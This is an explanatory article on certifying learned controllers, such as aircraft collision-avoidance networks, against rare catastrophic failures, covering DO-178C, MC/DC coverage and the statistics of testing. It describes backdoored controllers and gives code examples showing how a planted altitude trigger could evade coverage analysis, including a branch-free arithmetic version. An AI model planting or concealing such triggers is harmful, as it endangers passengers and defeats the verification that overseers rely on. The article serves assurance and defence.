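# Assuring Learned Controllers Against Rare Catastrophic Failures Through Independent Testing

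## What are rare catastrophic failures in a learned controller?

A learned controller is a computer program, usually a neural network, that controls a machine and whose behaviour comes from training instead of rules written by a programmer. Engineers have built them to drive cars, guide robots and determine which way an aircraft should turn when another comes too close. A catastrophic failure is one that can kill people or destroy the machine, so even one is unacceptable. Rare catastrophic failures are hard to deal with because a controller can pass every test and work for years before it receives the sensor readings that make it fail.

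Safety-critical industries rely on certification, which *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines as a third party's written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. Much of the evidence comes from independent testing, in which people outside the development team design, run or judge the tests. Both practices developed around code that people can read.

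### How training makes a controller

A programmer writes the rules for ordinary software, but a training procedure derives a learned system's rules from data. Tambon and colleagues consider this difference the main reason learned systems cannot meet the established safety standards.

Training a neural network produces a long list of numbers, called weights and biases. The network passes its inputs through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every value it receives by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. In the most common design, it outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Huang, Kroening and colleagues give a toy example in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), with inputs 0 and 1 and all biases at zero. A neuron with weights 4 and 1 outputs 1. Another in the same layer, with weights 0 and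 −2, has a sum of −2 and outputs zero. In a controller that chooses among a few actions, the last layer has one neuron per action, and the controller takes the action with the highest score.

A working system has the same structure on a larger scale. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies HCAS, an open-source prototype that advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to carry on. It consists of 40 small networks, each with three inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and its relative heading. A network of this type with five inner layers of 50 neurons has 10,655 weights and biases. An engineer can print them all but won't find a rule such as "if the intruder is on the left, turn right".

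Engineers accept this loss of readability because a network can store nearly the same decisions as a raw decision table in a fraction of the space. The table for the full collision-avoidance system behind HCAS takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while the latest versions of one widely used flight computer have 512 megabytes of memory. In other applications, such as finding a runway in a camera image, engineers use a network because nobody knows how to write the rules.

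Controllers are trained in two main ways. In supervised learning, engineers supply examples with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between its outputs and those answers. The HCAS networks learn this way from the decision table. In reinforcement learning, the controller acts in an environment, normally a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for the results instead of the right answers. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to favour actions that earned more reward, so the training data depends on what the controller tried. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) deferred reinforcement learning in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (2024) and first covered it in the draft of Issue 03, released for consultation (EASA, 2026).

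Both methods usually optimise an average over many examples. A mistake in a situation that makes up one example in ten million barely changes that average, so training does almost nothing to correct it, however deadly it would be.

### How many inputs fail, and how often they arrive

"Rare" can mean that only a small share of the controller's possible inputs make it fail, or that inputs that make it fail seldom occur in use.

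The frequency depends on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define the probability of failure per random input for a classifier, and the definition carries over to a controller with a finite set of inputs:

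λ = Σ I(x) · Op(x)

The sum is over every possible input x. I(x) is 1 if the controller fails on x and 0 if it does not, and Op(x) is the probability that x is the next input. The sum therefore weights each failing input by how often it arises, unlike the simple fraction of inputs that fail, which weights all inputs equally.

The share of possible inputs on which a controller fails can be very different from how often it fails in operation. If a controller fails on only one combination of sensor readings, but the sensors report that combination each time the aircraft powers up, it fails on every flight. Another controller might fail on half of all combinations, but if each of those pairs a cruising altitude with zero airspeed, the failure never occurs unless a sensor is faulty. Moving an aircraft from quiet airspace to a busy airport can also change its failure rate, even if the network's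 weights stay the same.

HCAS gives a realistic case. In the designs that Christensen and colleagues recommend, the networks reproduce at least 97% of the entries in the decision tables. Each HCAS network covers a table of 53,792 encounters, and 3% of such a table is about 1,600. That figure is a count. It gives no indication of how many flights would run into one of the wrong entries, or of how many of those entries would turn the aircraft towards the intruder instead of merely turning it more sharply than necessary. (The design they propose stores the correct answers for the wrong entries in a separate table.)

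Dong and colleagues' formula assumes that successive inputs are independent. But a controller that reads its sensors many times a second gets nearly the same input each time, so one difficult encounter can produce a long run of inputs on which it fails, or none. Engineers therefore usually state a controller's failure rate per hour of operation.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. For HCAS, these are distances up to 56,000 feet, any bearing, and a fixed speed of 200 feet per second for both aircraft. The domain defines which inputs count, and the profile adds how likely each one is. In practice the two overlap, because EASA wants the domain to include the distribution of each operating parameter as well as its range. The domain is also hard to define. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*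 (2026) points out that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions.

Unintended behaviour is behaviour that no requirement specifies. EASA defines it a little more narrowly, as unexpected operation contrary to the intended function. In a conventional program, a reviewer can sometimes find such behaviour by spotting a block of code that matches no requirement, but a weight in a network does not correspond to any single requirement. A trigger is an input, or a small set or sequence of inputs, that causes behaviour the controller shows on no other inputs. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes instant triggers, such as a three-by-three-pixel patch in the corner of an image, from sequential triggers, such as a particular series of moves over four time steps. A tester who feeds the controller only isolated readings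 will never set off a sequential trigger.

### Where rare failures come from

The most common source is a gap in the training data. The controller meets a situation that its examples hardly covered, and the weights, which fit the common cases, produce an arbitrary or inadequate output. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded section of road, and the company recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026). According to the defect description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the car might detect a flooded lane on faster roads and slow down, but not stop. The cause could have been a gap in training, but it could also have been a gap in hand-written code or in the requirements. In November Waymo issued two more recalls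 over other unusual conditions, closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control, as Sinkewicz reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (2026).

Such gaps can escape notice through what EASA calls a "novelty". This is an input that lies within every range the engineers listed for the operational design domain, but would have fallen outside the domain if they had thought to list one more parameter, such as the depth of standing water.

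Accidental faults can occur even when the training data is complete. Christensen and colleagues trained the HCAS networks on every entry in the table, and the networks still got some entries wrong. The researchers suspect the errors come from how angles are represented, because bearings of 180° and −180° are the same direction but are given to the network as numbers at opposite ends of a scale.

A second source is an attacker who searches for inputs that fool an honestly trained model. Huang and colleagues trace these "adversarial examples" to 2014 work by Szegedy and colleagues, which showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify an image. EASA classes these as evasion attacks and gives a hypothetical aviation example in which someone projects images onto a runway and a landing aid warns the pilot of an object that is not there. The attacker exploits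 a weakness that is an unintended by-product of training.

A backdoor, by contrast, is deliberate, although the operator who bought the controller doesn't intend the behaviour it causes. An attacker puts a trigger and a harmful response into the model, either during training, by tampering with the data or the rewards, or afterwards, by altering the weights. Yu and colleagues define a backdoored controller as one that behaves approximately like a clean one on every input without the trigger, and approximately as the attacker wishes on inputs with it. Researchers have planted such triggers in many simulated agents, and *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports a successful attack on a real wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, using triggers that an attacker can print out.

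An attacker also makes failure rates from ordinary use a poor guide to future failures. When a failure comes from a gap in the data, nature and traffic determine how often the failing input occurs, so last year's flights are a fair guide to next year's. An adversarial example or a backdoor may have a probability close to zero in ordinary use and then occur on the day the attacker chooses. The attacker has changed the operational profile without changing the set of failing inputs.

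### Two cases

A hypothetical collision-avoidance controller illustrates these differences. It reads eight 16-bit sensor values, 128 bits in all, and chooses a steering direction ten times a second. Its inputs resemble those of HCAS, which fully describes an encounter with seven quantities: distance, bearing, relative heading, two speeds, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory. Two versions of the controller each have one flaw and otherwise work perfectly.

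In Case A the flaw is accidental. The controller turns towards the other aircraft in an unusual kind of encounter that its training barely covered. An aircraft in normal service meets this encounter about once in ten million flight hours. Few operators would ever see the failure, but it is a hundred times more frequent than aviation's usual target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

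In Case B, someone has planted a backdoor. The controller turns towards the other aircraft only when 64 chosen bits of the 128-bit input match a fixed pattern. The other 64 bits can take any value, so 2^64 inputs trigger the turn, but these are only one in every 2^64 possible inputs.

The description of Case A includes a rate, but that of Case B cannot until someone specifies where the 64 bits come from. If they come from undisturbed sensors in ordinary flight, the match would be a coincidence. Its likelihood would depend on which bits the attacker picked, because the leading bits of an altitude reading change slowly while the last few are mostly noise. If the attacker can influence the sensor readings, for instance by broadcasting false positions for a nearby aircraft, they may be able to arrange the match.

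### Three claims about a tested controller

If an independent laboratory tests one of these controllers and finds nothing wrong, people may claim that no failure was seen, that failures are rarer than some stated rate, or that no such behaviour exists.

"No failure was seen" is a statement about the test record. To support it, the laboratory needs an accurate log and a reliable way to recognise a failure. If the testers count only collisions, for example, a turn towards an intruder that happens to miss it will be logged as a success. The statement is true of both Case A and Case B as long as nobody has triggered the flaw.

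"Failures are rarer than some rate" is a statistical claim about future use. It needs a stated rate, a confidence level, enough tests, and test inputs that follow the operational profile. The claim can be true even if the controller is flawed. The controller in Case A fails less than once in a million flight hours, but at least once in a billion. The controller in Case B can fail less than once in a billion hours of ordinary flight and still contain the backdoor.

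The claim "no such behaviour exists" covers every input, including those that nobody expects. A single counterexample refutes it, but passing tests prove it only if they cover every possible input. Exhaustive testing is possible for a small system. Christensen and colleagues compare the HCAS networks with the correct answer at every point of their tables, about two million points in total. The result holds only at those grid points, and they note that covering the continuous space in between takes a different method, which checks whole regions at once. A controller with 128 bits of input has far too many possible inputs for any computer to try one by one, so the claim has to rest on a mathematical argument about the network or on a design that makes the behaviour impossible.

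Whether anyone needs the claim of absence is disputed. Dong and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no verdict on whether any failing input exists is "neither necessary nor realistically achievable". They reason that every practical application tolerates some risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of failure is below a required threshold. This approach is sensible for accidental faults like Case A, and it matches how engineers treat metal fatigue or engine failure. It is much weaker for Case B, because the threshold applies to a probability under a given operational profile, and an attacker who knows the pattern and can reach the sensors need not follow that profile.

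## How does certification of ordinary software deal with rare failures?

Aviation regulators set a numerical limit on catastrophic failures, much like the threshold that Dong and colleagues recommend. For software, engineers follow a prescribed development process instead of measuring against this limit. One step is to search for code that no requirement calls for, which in ordinary software can expose a trigger that no tester would ever hit by chance.

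### The one-in-a-billion target

The limit applies to "failure conditions", which are effects on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever faults cause them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), classes a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that engineers do not expect it to happen even once in the working lives of all aircraft of that type. Its probability must be about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. The limit is about one in ten million for hazardous conditions, which might kill a few people, and about one in 100,000 for major ones.

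The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that all of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up the risk from every hazard to check that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The figure therefore applies to each failure condition, not the whole aircraft, and it rests on rough estimates.

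The FAA also forbids any design in which a single failure is catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers usually comply by adding backups, and for hardware they can then calculate how often all the units will fail together. If each of two independent pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

This calculation doesn't work for programming mistakes. Software does not wear out, so a mistake is in every copy from the first day, and three computers running the same program will all fail on the same input. Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, notes in *Introduction to DO-178C* that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone would also take far more hours than any test programme has.

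The FAA's alternative is "development assurance", planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The FAA still allows exhaustive testing for simple systems. For complex systems, where engineers may be unable to list or test every possible state, they choose how rigorous the development must be according to how bad a failure would be. The resulting grade, the design assurance level, describes the work that went into the software and is not a prediction that it will fail less than once in a billion hours.

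### DO-178C, step by step

The standard for this work is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA completed in 2011 with its European counterpart. EASA, in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, accepts it as a means of certifying airborne software and expects applicants to satisfy every objective for their software's level. A safety assessment outside DO-178C assigns that level.

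The coverage column below follows *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), which describes the previous edition, DO-178B. DO-178C kept these coverage requirements. The objective counts come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Structural coverage demanded | Objectives | Objectives with independence |
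|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statements, decisions and MC/DC | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | Statements and decisions | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | Statements | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | None | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | None | 0 | 0 |

"With independence" means that someone who did not produce an item must verify it, as *What is DO-178C* (Ansys) explains. The counts in the last column are uncertain. Another common tally is 30, 18, 5 and 2 for Levels A to D, three fewer than the table gives at each level. Level B has 13 more than Level C in both tallies, and *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) lists 13 verification objectives that need independence at Level B. One is checking that the source code complies with its requirements.

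Developers begin with the system requirements that the aircraft's engineers have allocated to software and turn them into high-level requirements, which state what the program must do. For example, a collision-avoidance system might have to advise a turn away from any aircraft on course to pass too close. From these, developers write low-level requirements that a programmer can code directly, such as the formula for the time to closest approach. Some requirements, such as how often to read a sensor, do not follow from anything at the level above. Developers must send these "derived" requirements to the safety assessors, because a choice that looks harmless to a programmer could endanger the aircraft.

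Developers then record links between requirements, code and tests, in both directions. A reviewer can follow the links down from the requirements to find any that nobody has implemented, and up from the code to find code that serves no requirement. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) describes how DO-178C turned these links into a separate record, called trace data, that developers must keep.

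Testers derive their tests from the requirements, not the code. Normal range tests use valid inputs, including those at the edges of the permitted range. Robustness tests use abnormal inputs, such as an impossible altitude, a missing sensor message or a bad starting state. The expected results must also come from the requirements because, according to official guidance quoted by Hayhurst and colleagues, a tester who starts from the code tends to treat whatever it outputs as the right answer.

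While these tests run, a tool records which parts of the program they execute, in order to find the parts they miss. This is called structural coverage analysis. A tester cannot write a test from the code just to run a missed line, because the coverage has to come from tests of requirements.

An engineer must then resolve each gap by finding out why the tests missed that code:

- The tests were incomplete. Testers write more of them from the existing requirements.
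- The requirements were incomplete. The code does something useful that nobody wrote down, so developers add the requirement and testers test it.
- The code has no requirement behind it. DO-178C's term is "extraneous code", which includes "dead code" left by a design error, and the usual remedy is to remove it.
- The code is there on purpose but switched off, perhaps because it serves an option that this aircraft does not have. Developers must show that this "deactivated code" cannot harm the rest of the program. The FAA notes that some had assured only the switch and not the code behind it, which DO-178C explicitly rules out.

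### Statements, decisions and MC/DC

Statement coverage is complete when every statement has run at least once. It is a weak measure because a statement can run for the wrong reason. Decision coverage is stricter and requires every decision to come out true in at least one test and false in another. A decision is a true-or-false expression that determines, for example, which way a program branches. For the decision "A or B", testers can achieve decision coverage with one test where only A is true and one where both are false, but the program would pass both tests even if the programmer had forgotten B.

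Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes this gap. A condition is an elementary true-or-false part of a decision, such as A or B here. MC/DC requires that the tests have used every entry and exit point of the program, that every decision and every condition has been both true and false, and that each condition has changed its decision's outcome on its own while the other conditions stayed fixed. (DO-178C also accepts a looser form in which other conditions may change if they cannot affect the outcome.)

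Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, work through the decision "A and B and C", which engineers draw as a three-input AND gate. Three inputs have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | true | false |
| 3 | true | false | true | false |
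| 4 | true | true | false | false |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes, so A has an effect of its own. Comparing test 1 with tests 3 and 4 shows the same for B and C. The other four combinations each have at least two false inputs, so changing any one input would leave the result false.

For an AND gate with n inputs, MC/DC needs n + 1 tests, while exhaustive testing needs 2ⁿ. With 36 inputs, that is 37 tests instead of about 69 billion, which would take 22 years to run at 100 tests a second. Expressions this long are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count from five Level A avionics units in which two of roughly 20,000 expressions had 36 or more conditions. About 81% had only one condition, in which case MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage.

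MC/DC sometimes requires testing every combination of inputs. The operation "A xor B" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. By the definition of MC/DC's inventors, Chilenski and Miller, three of the four combinations are enough to test it. Hayhurst and Veerhusen consider the same operation written as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and tested with both inputs true, only A true, and only B true. When both inputs are true, "not (A and B)" is false, so the whole expression is false whatever "A or B" gives, and the test doesn't check the OR. To see the OR produce a false result, the tester has to add the case where both inputs are false, which makes all four combinations. The number of tests therefore depends on how the programmer wrote the code as well as on what it computes.

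Other industries have similar rules. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, and ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has four levels from A to D. Both recommend test methods according to the level and highly recommend MC/DC at the strictest one.

### How coverage exposes a hidden branch

Both NASA papers on MC/DC quote three official purposes for coverage analysis. It provides evidence that developers have verified the code structure to the degree the software's level requires, shows how thorough the requirements-based tests were, and supports the claim that the software has no unintended functions. DO-178B added it for the last purpose, because tests based on requirements may never run code that has no requirement. If the tests prove that every intended function works, and the analysis shows that they adequately tested all the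 code, together they give "a greater level of confidence that there are no unintended functions".

Suppose that somebody has added this branch to a conventional collision-avoidance program:

`if altitude = 31337 then turn := TOWARDS_INTRUDER;`

No requirement mentions 31,337 feet. Testers will try ordinary altitudes, the top and bottom of the permitted range and some impossible values, but almost certainly not that one. Every test passes, but the assignment after "then" has never run, so the coverage tool lists it as unexecuted and an engineer has to explain it. The engineer cannot trace the assignment to a requirement and cannot count a test written just to run it. If a tester happened to pick 31,337, the aircraft would turn the wrong way and the test would fail.

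The method can be powerful against triggers because the engineer finds the branch without guessing the number. If the backdoor in Case B were written as ordinary code, it would compare the input with a stored pattern and run harmful instructions on a match. The coverage tool would list those instructions as unexecuted after any set of tests that missed the pattern.

A more careful attacker might put the trigger inside a decision that the program needs anyway:

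`if intruder_on_right or altitude = 31337 then turn := LEFT;`

This program turns left at 31,337 feet even when the other aircraft is on the left. Testers can now achieve full statement and decision coverage with two ordinary encounters, one with the intruder on the right and one with it on the left. Those two encounters do not achieve MC/DC, which requires a test in which the altitude condition alone makes the decision true. The trigger could therefore pass coverage analysis unnoticed at Level B but would show up as a gap at Level A.

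A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, could add a branch that appears nowhere in the source. At Level A, developers must therefore verify any machine code they cannot trace directly to source statements.

### What coverage misses

Coverage analysis exposes an unintended function only if the function has its own piece of program structure. Many faults do not.

The simplest example is a wrong entry in a lookup table. A program may read its advisory from a table with just one statement, which a single test covers. The other 53,791 entries in an HCAS table could then all be wrong, and statement coverage would still be 100%. A wrong constant is the same problem on a smaller scale. *An Empirical Evaluation of the MC/DC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) reports tests of satellite software in which a threshold for rotation speed was 1.7453 radians per second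 instead of 0.0017453. Tests of what the software was supposed to do revealed the mistake, but merely running the statement that used the threshold would not have revealed it.

DO-178C partly addresses this with objectives for "parameter data items", which are data files that influence a program's behaviour. Developers must verify that such a file is correct and complete. They can do this if they know what each value should be, as they would for a table of engine limits. (A neural network's weights are also data, and nobody has a list of correct values for them.)

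Arithmetic can also fail at a single value. A program that divides the distance to another aircraft by the closing speed works until the closing speed is exactly zero. A good tester will try zero, but statement coverage does not require it. An attacker could even rewrite the altitude trigger as arithmetic:

`d := altitude - 31337;`
`turn := turn * (1 - 2 * (1 / (1 + d*d)));`

In whole-number division, which drops any remainder, 1 / (1 + d*d) equals 1 when d is zero and 0 for every other value of d. The program therefore reverses the turn only at 31,337 feet. The code has no branch and no true-or-false condition, so one test at any altitude gives complete coverage of both lines, including MC/DC. The best defence is a reviewer who reads the second line and asks which requirement it serves. DO-178C requires such reviews, but they work only if a person can read the code.

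Neither tests nor coverage will reveal a missing requirement. If nobody thought about a certain kind of encounter, there is no test for it and no special code for coverage analysis to flag as untested. The program handles it with a general rule that tests of other encounters have already exercised. Case A could arise in conventional software in this way. Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178C takes the system requirements as given, so developers can follow the standard faithfully and still end up correctly implementing bad requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software was doing what its designers had specified when it repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

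### Does MC/DC find real errors?

Developers have long complained about MC/DC. In a 1999 industry survey that Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite, 74% of respondents called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive, and many in the industry doubted that it found enough errors to justify the expense.

Hayhurst and Veerhusen analyzed on paper whether tests that achieve MC/DC of a correct logical requirement would reveal a single mistake in the code. The tests generally detect a wrong operator, such as OR in place of AND, although to tell OR from XOR they must include the case where both inputs are true. They also detect most wrong operands. If the code has "A and C" where it should have "A and B", six of the eight possible minimal test sets give a wrong result. A seventh gives the right results but fails the coverage analysis because it does not achieve MC/DC of the faulty code. The eighth misses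 the error because B and C have the same value in every test.

Misplaced brackets are harder to detect. The expressions "A and (B or C)" and "(A and B) or C" give different results only when A is false and C is true. Hayhurst and Veerhusen give a set of four tests that never uses that combination but still achieves full MC/DC of both expressions. Both expressions pass every test, so full MC/DC does not prove that even the logic it covers is correct.

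Dupuy and Leveson tried the method on the attitude control program of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite. The program had about 6,000 lines of C and ten operating modes, and its failure could have ended the mission. They first tested it against its specification in a simulator, then measured MC/DC and wrote more tests to cover what the first tests had missed.

The first stage found many errors, including the wrong threshold. Most of the remaining gaps were in code for handling faults, such as bad sensor data or a clock that jumps backwards, because the simulated flights never produced those faults. Most of this code worked when Dupuy and Leveson tested it, but selecting an incorrect magnetometer value crashed the program, and a permanent fault in one sun sensor would have made the program discard the data from all of the sun sensors.

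Their most telling find was an error in how the program handled the solar paddles. An early version stored 1 when the paddles were open. A later version used four bits, one per paddle, so "all open" became 15, but some of the code still checked for 1. The satellite would therefore have used the wrong figures for its mass distribution after opening its paddles. The simulator tests missed the error because the two sets of figures were similar and the satellite still flew almost normally. The coverage tool exposed it by showing that the branch for open paddles had never run.

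The coverage work took about 40% of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson conclude that it was worth the effort and that a weaker measure would not have been enough. Their results are better evidence for investigating unexecuted code than for MC/DC in particular. They report only one problem that MC/DC alone was certain to reveal, and it would have caused no damage. Decision coverage would also have exposed the paddle error, though they attribute this to how that decision was written. Only 11% of the program's decisions had more than one condition, so the two measures rarely differed. They also acknowledge that the study covers a single program.

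### What the safety record proves

The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because it judges from experience in service that the level of safety achieved with them remains acceptable. This is good evidence that the whole approach works for the kinds of systems airlines have flown, but much weaker evidence for any one part of it. Aircraft also have backups, monitors and pilots that can prevent a software error from becoming an accident, and there is no comparable fleet whose developers skipped coverage analysis. According to Holloway and Graydon, the people who wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but even they agreed little on the specific reasons.

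The record of certified software doesn't prove that a particular program has no rare failures, and a new program has no record of its own. The record is least informative about failures that someone triggers deliberately. The FAA's safety analysis covers external events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of these events excludes sabotage, which aviation covers in separate security standards.

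## How low a failure rate can testing demonstrate?

A test programme that finds no failures sets an upper bound on the failure rate. More tests lower this bound, but far too slowly to demonstrate the failure rates that aviation requires.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails each test with probability p and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that testers see at least one failure is

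1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. The accidental flaw in Case A causes one failure in about ten million flight hours. If a laboratory flies that controller in realistic traffic for 100,000 hours, np is 0.01 and the chance of seeing a failure is about 1%. That testing would take a single aircraft more than 11 years of continuous flight.

Testers can bound the failure probability p by finding the value at which n passes in a row would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so n tests without a failure support the claim that p is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, it rises to 4.7 if one test fails and 6.3 if two fail.

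The laboratory's 100,000 failure-free hours therefore support a failure rate below 3 in 100,000 per hour. That bound is true of Case A, but it is 30,000 times weaker than aviation's limit of one in a billion. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the failure-free hours needed for the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508. Demonstrating a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour takes 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years, and demonstrating a rate below 10⁻⁹ would take ten times as long.

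Here, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the ceiling, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing this many tests without a failure. The probability that the true rate is below the ceiling also depends on what engineers had reason to believe before testing, so it need not be 95%.

### Butler and Finelli's calculation

The best-known statement of the problem comes from two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. (This is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour.) Such a system runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testers can share the hours among several copies:

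| Copies on test | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli note that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Test times based on waiting for a single failure are optimistic, because one failure is too little data to estimate a rate well.

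A flight controller that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in ten hours. If its probability of failure over those ten hours must not exceed 10⁻⁹, the permitted probability of failure on each input is 10⁻⁹ ÷ 360,000, or 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Developers usually test a program, fix the bugs they find and test again, and the time between failures tends to grow. Reliability-growth models fit a curve to this history and extend it to try to predict a very low failure rate without observing it. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six recorded stages of debugging. If the trend continued perfectly, the developers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so at ten inputs a second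 they would need about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Real debugging records show the same diminishing returns. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 1,054 seconds after 130. Nearly 12 times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. Testing tends to find frequent bugs early, so the remaining ones are rare. In a large set of IBM problem reports that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults would each appear about once in 5,000 years of running.

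Littlewood's second objection, which he considers more serious for safety systems with modest targets, is that a growth model assumes the latest fix worked. If the fix introduced a new fault instead, the program could be much worse than before, and the earlier record would not show it. The conservative course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free tests since the repair.

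### Slow systems and fast simulators

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that handle few inputs per flight or per hour and can be tested quickly on each one. A system that receives one input a day handles few in its working life, so each input can have a higher probability of failure for the same overall target. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected time until the first failure falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. With one input a month, it falls to 16 days.

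Emergency shutdown systems come closest to this. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain acts only on demand. It was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, and engineers ran a test of that size after the plant was licensed. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reports that his team's automated equipment could check 320 cases a second on each processor core. A 32-core machine could therefore try every input of a small algorithm with 27 bits of input within a day. For software that has to run in real time, he thinks even the 4.6 million hours needed to show a rate of one failure per million hours is "stretching the bounds of plausibility".

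Butler and Finelli dismissed the exception for flight control systems because they handle at least ten inputs a second and their computers have little speed to spare. The second reason is weaker for a small neural network. Three billion hours at ten inputs a second is about 10¹⁴ inputs. A network with 10,655 weights and biases, the size of the collision-avoidance network described earlier, needs roughly 21,000 arithmetic operations per input. A graphics processor that sustains ten trillion operations a second could process all the inputs in under three days.

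The difficulty then moves from the controller to the simulator. It has to generate three billion hours of traffic in which even the rarest encounters appear about as often as they do in the sky, and something has to judge every response. If the people who built the simulator never thought of the encounter in Case A, the controller will never meet it, however many hours they run. (Testers can also make rare encounters common and correct for it afterwards, but they still need to know the true frequencies.)

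### What prior belief adds

In the same year as Butler and Finelli, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by treating the failure rate as unknown and asking what an observer should expect after a period without failures. As Littlewood recounts, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing. This assumes the observer initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, in which case the probability of surviving a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). To bring the chance of failure in the next hour to one in a billion, the observer needs about a billion failure-free hours.

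Engineers usually know how a system was designed and what earlier checks found, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine this prior knowledge with the test results. But the method normally requires a complete prior, meaning a probability distribution over all possible failure rates. Tests that produce no failures provide little information about the shape of this distribution, so an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the result.

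In conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer states only a belief he or she can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below this goal", rather than a full prior. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to driverless cars. It compares them with human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, according to a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. By the rule of three, a driverless car needs 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers.

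Zhao and colleagues suppose that the developers aimed for a car 100 times safer than a human driver. With no deaths in the record, the least favourable prior assigns all the probability of success to a death rate exactly at this goal, and all the remaining probability to a rate just above the human one. If the engineer is 90% sure that the developers succeeded, the odds of success are 9 to 1 before any driving. A final confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the driving only has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, and 69 million such miles are enough. The table's rows for 10% and 90% give Zhao and colleagues' figures, and the other two rows follow from the same formula.

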